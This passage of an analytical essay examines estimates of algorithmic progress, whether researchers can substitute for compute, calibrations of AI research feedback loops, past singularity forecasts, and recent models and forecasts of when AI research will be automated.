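| Mainly pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency with a 4.5-month doubling time | 6.3-fold | 1.7 |
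| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

MIRI's much higher figure of 16-fold to 60-fold is for catching up to levels that others may already have reached. A laboratory at the frontier presumably can't expect that rate, because nobody has yet shown it which methods work.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly threefold to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that rate than it seems, because one is a statistical estimate for training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

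All such estimates depend on knowing how much compute developers used, because researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as the part of an improvement that extra training compute can't explain. Outsiders have had little reliable information about developers' compute use since 2024.

If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor every year, they would still get its growth rate right. But if their estimate was correct last year and is twice the true figure this year, a measured threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would actually be sixfold.

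### Gains that need scale

The gap that Hans Gundlach and others found between small and large models suggests that most improvements work best at large scale. If they do, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from new algorithms than the historical record implies.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

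They also suggest a reason for more optimism. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a University of Chicago finding that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and test.

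### Whether researchers can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily labour can replace experimental compute. They assume that companies minimise the cost of research and therefore use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2. With a fixed number of chips, an intelligence explosion would still be possible if σ were above 1, but if it were below 1, research effort would reach a limit however much labour was added.

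They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. Computing prices came from chip rental rates.

They estimated σ for both versions of their model, the first with raw compute and the second with the number of near-frontier experiments. The table also includes the checks they ran.

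| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the main estimates, compute replaces labour easily in the first version and hardly at all in the second. The second version's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

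The two versions disagree because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as its relative price fell, which is what they would do if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use staff instead.

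Both answers are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. (Josh You's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs.) A constant error wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time would. The assumption especially weakens the second version because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

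The paper describes its checks as giving similar results, but with different compute prices the first version's σ is 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore less robust than the paper suggests.

In practice, though, a σ just below 1 would hardly limit research. If compute and labour have equal weight, unlimited labour could raise research effort about 300-fold with a σ of 0.89. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates a ceiling of about 30-fold for a σ of roughly 0.83. The same formula gives a sixfold ceiling for a σ of 0.71. An explosion that compressed years of progress into months would be possible under the first two ceilings but very difficult under the third.

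Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a laboratory could keep speeding them up on the same chips. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need without running experiments near the frontier.

Experiments could do more to settle whether the gains compound than further analysis of old data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

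### The September 2026 calibration

All the estimates of r describe what would happen after AI had taken over the research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra's 166 as the leading score in September 2026.

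The condition, which follows from their model of feedback loops, is that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1: the returns to research effort, the rise in research effort from more capable AI, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled too, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
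2. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm). If better algorithms help as much as extra compute, the last of the three numbers is 6.5.
3. For the product to exceed 1, each point on the index must therefore add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, to the logarithm of research effort. This is a rise of roughly 15% per point.
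4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.087, which is roughly 9% per point.
5. The product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, so the feedback isn't strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

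Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 9%, effort grows about 1.9-fold. But with r at 1, effort has to triple for the next year's progress to match the previous year's, so outside inputs such as new staff and chips must make up the difference. At 15% per point, AI would supply the whole increase.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a gain in people's output, and people are only one input to research. If labour has a third of the weight and compute the rest, quadrupling people's output raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, and the product falls to 0.19. The figures also refer to different models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

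### What would reverse the result

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the product to reach 1.

| Input | Value used | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Index points gained when algorithmic efficiency triples | 7.1 | 12.7 |
| Productivity gain over 16 index points | 4-fold | 11.7-fold |
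| Index points over which the fourfold gain occurred | 16 | 9 |

Faster algorithmic progress is one plausible way to reverse the result. Ho's tenfold estimate would raise the product to 1.18, while a 6.3-fold rate would leave it just below 1, at 0.95. The higher rates have some support because the index measures finished models, while the threefold figure mostly leaves out post-training. However, if labour has only a third of the weight, even the tenfold rate gives a product of 0.39.

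Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If total effort grew fourfold, the product would fall to 0.45. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting those agents as research effort would lower r further, unless algorithmic progress had sped up too.

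The last row of the table is the most important, because 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI tools changed greatly. If the first seven points did not raise productivity and the next nine produced the whole fourfold gain, the most recent models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is probably rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

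Chan and colleagues cite this calculation to support their conclusion that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The calibration supports the first claim, at least on average. The second depends on how the return per point is changing, and the calibration covers only one interval, with no measurements within it. Testing this directly would be hard even for Anthropic. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would need to detect whether switching models made its research 15% more productive, and its staff survey is far too imprecise for that.

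The two groups also start from different values of r. In the standard model, full automation makes the other two numbers multiply to 1, so the result depends only on r. A fully automated laboratory would progress at a steady exponential rate if r is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use, but would accelerate if r is between 1.2 and 1.9, the range Chan and colleagues use.

### Faster progress in 2026

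Later figures suggest that AI progress has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found progress at Anthropic to be twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI's own contribution was much of the reason. But METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

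This is consistent with a product of 0.56, because feedback below the threshold still adds to progress, and Anthropic's staff and experimental compute have kept growing.

OpenAI's figures show an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models, which measures how badly they predict the next fragment of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since.

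The slow period exaggerates the contrast. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but scored little better, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

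OpenAI attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. To estimate the feedback from this curve, researchers would need to know the training compute used for each model and the research effort behind the improvements between them.

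## Forecasts and their record

At least one dated singularity has already come and gone. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026:

N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. Because 0.99 is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the time remaining halves.

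The reasoning resembles the case for recursive self-improvement. As most animals become more crowded, they compete for food and their population growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three researchers supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. Their equation is the standard growth equation, with population in place of algorithmic efficiency and a growth exponent p of about 2.

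The curve fitted past population well, with a typical error of 7%, and von Foerster's team gave the date a margin of only five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite. The team used the date to draw attention to population growth, which it wanted governments to control.

The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates. The growth columns give the average yearly rate over the decade that follows.

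| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | – | – |
| Mid-2026 | 479 | 8.3 | – | – |

Population stayed above the curve for more than 30 years. Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in 1987, and Willms still put population ahead in 1994 in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. On today's estimates, population fell below the curve at about that time. But its growth rate had dropped to the curve's rate in the 1970s and was well below it in the 1980s, so anyone tracking only population size would have noticed the forecast's failure about 15 years late.

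### Why the curve failed

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to its omission of resource limits. But food per person rose while population growth slowed, so hunger doesn't explain the slowdown. Birth rates fell because parents chose to have fewer children, especially as they became richer and more of their children survived.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, traced world population back to one million BC and found that, for most of that time, its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer proposed that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. In his model, this loop weakens once incomes rise far enough that people have fewer children.

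Kremer also tested the link from people to ideas without fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had the most advanced technology when Europeans reached the others around 10,000 years later. The Old World was indeed the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out. With so few regions, other explanations are possible, but the result supports the link. The model's other link, from ideas back to population growth, failed after the 1960s.

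Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could repair that link by letting people turn money into researchers. A company that profits from its AI can buy chips and run more copies within months, so adding researchers this way doesn't depend on birth rates. But the loop still depends on someone wanting to pay for it, and the historical curve doesn't show that anyone will.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a similar curve to world economic output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, so the model produced a range of dates instead of one. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't expect literal infinity, and took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable. World output has grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades just before, which, like the slowdown in population growth, is a warning that the trend may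 not continue.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. If cheap computing can easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their money on it, productivity should accelerate, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital should climb towards 100%. Most of the tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that they would have taken roughly a century to reach one. Nordhaus's data predate large language models, and national statistics would react late anyway, since a laboratory could do several years of research in one before its products had much effect on productivity.

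### Dates for machine intelligence

In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that within 30 years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Aware that enthusiasts had been promising this for decades, he also gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The 30 years ended in 2023 without an AI that was superhuman across the board. Vinge was right that none would appear before the early end of his range, and the late end has not yet passed. AI now beats experts at a number of tasks, including some that matter for AI research, but people still choose the research problems at the companies that build it. This is a respectable record for a forecast made when few people had used the web, though the range was 25 years wide. Vinge's more distinctive claim, that prediction would fail once such minds appeared, has not yet been tested.

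AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews other early forecasts. In 1988 Moravec estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010, but in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put the chance of it by 2028 at 50% since 2001. The review calls the record of this method surprisingly good. That seems generous, since Moravec's first date was wrong and Kurzweil's and Legg's haven't arrived, though all three men's forecasts now look better than most of their contemporaries'.

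More detailed models erred in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the compute needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson predicted 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Participants in forecasting tournaments have also tended to underestimate AI. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts had put it at 8.6%.

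In a large 2023 survey of academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought much about either.

### Asking researchers about an explosion

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers who had thought about recursive self-improvement, out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

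Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, most often about scarce compute, which came up in 11. Many evidently thought an explosion was possible and dangerous but were not confident it would happen.

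Most researchers at the AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail first-hand, but sceptics pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. These influences make the split hard to use as evidence for either side.

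The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and others were included because they had published on self-improvement or attended workshops on related topics. Field and colleagues don't claim that their numbers represent the whole field, and the interviews are more useful for showing where people disagree. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate, which fits the later results on research taste.

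Half of the 20 people who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable AI for their own use, because selling it would help competitors and use up chips. Only a fifth expected companies to release it publicly. If companies hold such systems back, outside forecasters will be working from old evidence when progress is fastest.

In a small 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with an uncertainty range that reaches threefold, which makes both probabilities look low. But the estimate covers one company over a short period, and the speed-up may not last.

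Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 is much bolder, and it rests on public benchmarks. The top score on one, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. METR's time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

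Clark concedes that AI can't yet produce radically new ideas, but argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is the weak point in his 60% forecast, because the benchmarks mostly measure well-defined work with checkable answers, and full automation also requires deciding what is worth doing. Clark did not expect the milestone in 2026 and thought a demonstration with a smaller model would probably come first.

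### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Its current model simulates a leading AI company, and each step of the simulation runs roughly as follows:

1. The company's chips and staff grow along an assumed path.
2. AI takes over some of the coding, which lets the company run more experiments, up to a limit set by its chips.
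3. AI also contributes research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own.
4. The number of experiments multiplied by their average value gives research effort. This raises software efficiency through the Jones equation, so each gain makes the next one harder to find.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute determines how good the next AI is at coding and at research, and the cycle repeats.

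The model has three main milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all AI research and has research taste equal to the best human's. Superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

After the first milestone, better coding helps less and less because chips limit how fast the company can run experiments. Further acceleration then depends mainly on research taste. In 38% of the December 2025 version's simulations, taste improved fast enough that each doubling of research speed took less time than the last, without extra chips or better coding. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, the fifth would take just over a year, and the company would need more chips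 to keep up the pace.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, also uses judgement to adjust its output. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out automated chip research and production.

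METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight settings instead of the larger model's 33. In its median case, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and in most simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. The broad prediction of very fast progress therefore doesn't depend on the larger model's details. But both models extrapolate the growth of compute and algorithms, so a slowdown in either compute or algorithms would undermine both forecasts.

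### Three ways to set the date

The model needs a measure of how far away the Automated Coder is to predict when it will arrive. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a whole coding staff. A mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two alternatives: AI companies' revenue and "uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers).

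The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one, which is the extra speed engineers get from AI, doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the true uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months. With an uplift of two and a doubling time of three and a half months, it would take 15 months.

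The doubling time relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from AI at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another about seven months later. The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this matters little unless the bias has been growing. Even a constant bias matters a lot, though, when the starting figure is so close to 1. If staff always overstate their speed by 50%, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true figures would be about 0.83 and 2.7. AI would then have slowed staff down at first, and the doubling time couldn't be calculated.

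All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak support, because the same people guessed the settings for each method and used the same model for the rest of the calculation. They also admit they may have favoured numbers that matched their existing views.

### How the forecasts moved

The model behind *AI 2027*, at its median settings, predicted a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of that shift came from assuming that early AI would speed up research less. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experimental compute, and revised settings each added about a year. Corrections to the model thus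 changed the date more than real-world events did.

Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the longer forecasts as proof that policy had been built on a fantasy. He was right that the original model deserved less trust than it got. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A forecast that lengthens by years and then shortens by more than a year within months could easily be wrong in either direction.

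The project has also graded the *AI 2027* scenario, and estimates that events have moved at about 70–90% of the pace it described. The section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, and so did the estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 was wrong, and one survey shows no rise in public attention to AI. Forecasters who grade themselves can be lenient, but the scenario contains enough specific claims for others to check the grading.

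### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

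The figures are so far apart because Anthropic postponed a training run and kept doing research. During the six weeks, researchers and existing models keep finding better methods, and the new model benefits from them when its training starts. The company loses the extra help the new model would have given if it had arrived on time. If that model would have made research 6% faster, 42 days of work with the old model is equivalent to a little under 40 days with the new one, a loss of about two and a half days.

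The result could be wrong because it depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would set progress back 14 days. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The result is also little help in judging Anthropic's position against its rivals, which was Amodei's point, because a competitor can release a better model during those six weeks.

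A waiting period has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait recurs with each new model, and it holds back research more as progress speeds up, because each new model is then further ahead of the one it replaces.

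### Dates and rankings

Current forecasts of automated research differ by years, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI can replace a company's software engineers | Median of mid-2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| Clark | AI can build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
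| METR | AI does over 99% of AI research | Median of late 2032 |

The first two are compatible with any of the others, since AI could write all the code, or finish long assigned projects, while people still chose the direction. Clark and METR do disagree, because Clark's 60% chance by the end of 2028 implies a median before then, about four years earlier than METR's. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

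Forecasters have done better at predicting the order of events than their timing. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to master coding first, then handle parts of research under human direction, and only later run whole projects. The company records from 2026 fit the first two stages. Models are also more reliable for ranking policies than for dating milestones, because the comparison uses the same assumptions with and without the policy, so many of the errors cancel. Even if an Automated Coder arrives three years later than the AI Futures Project expects, a repeated 60-day wait would probably still delay superintelligence much more than postponing one training run would.

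The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from guesses about politics, but if governments or companies slow development, a late milestone won't show that the forecast was wrong. Progress is also becoming harder to measure. Kokotajlo worries that by 2027 METR may have to stop estimating time horizons because it costs too much to build long enough tasks and pay people to complete them. Forecasters would then lose one of their main ways to tell steady exponential progress from an acceleration.
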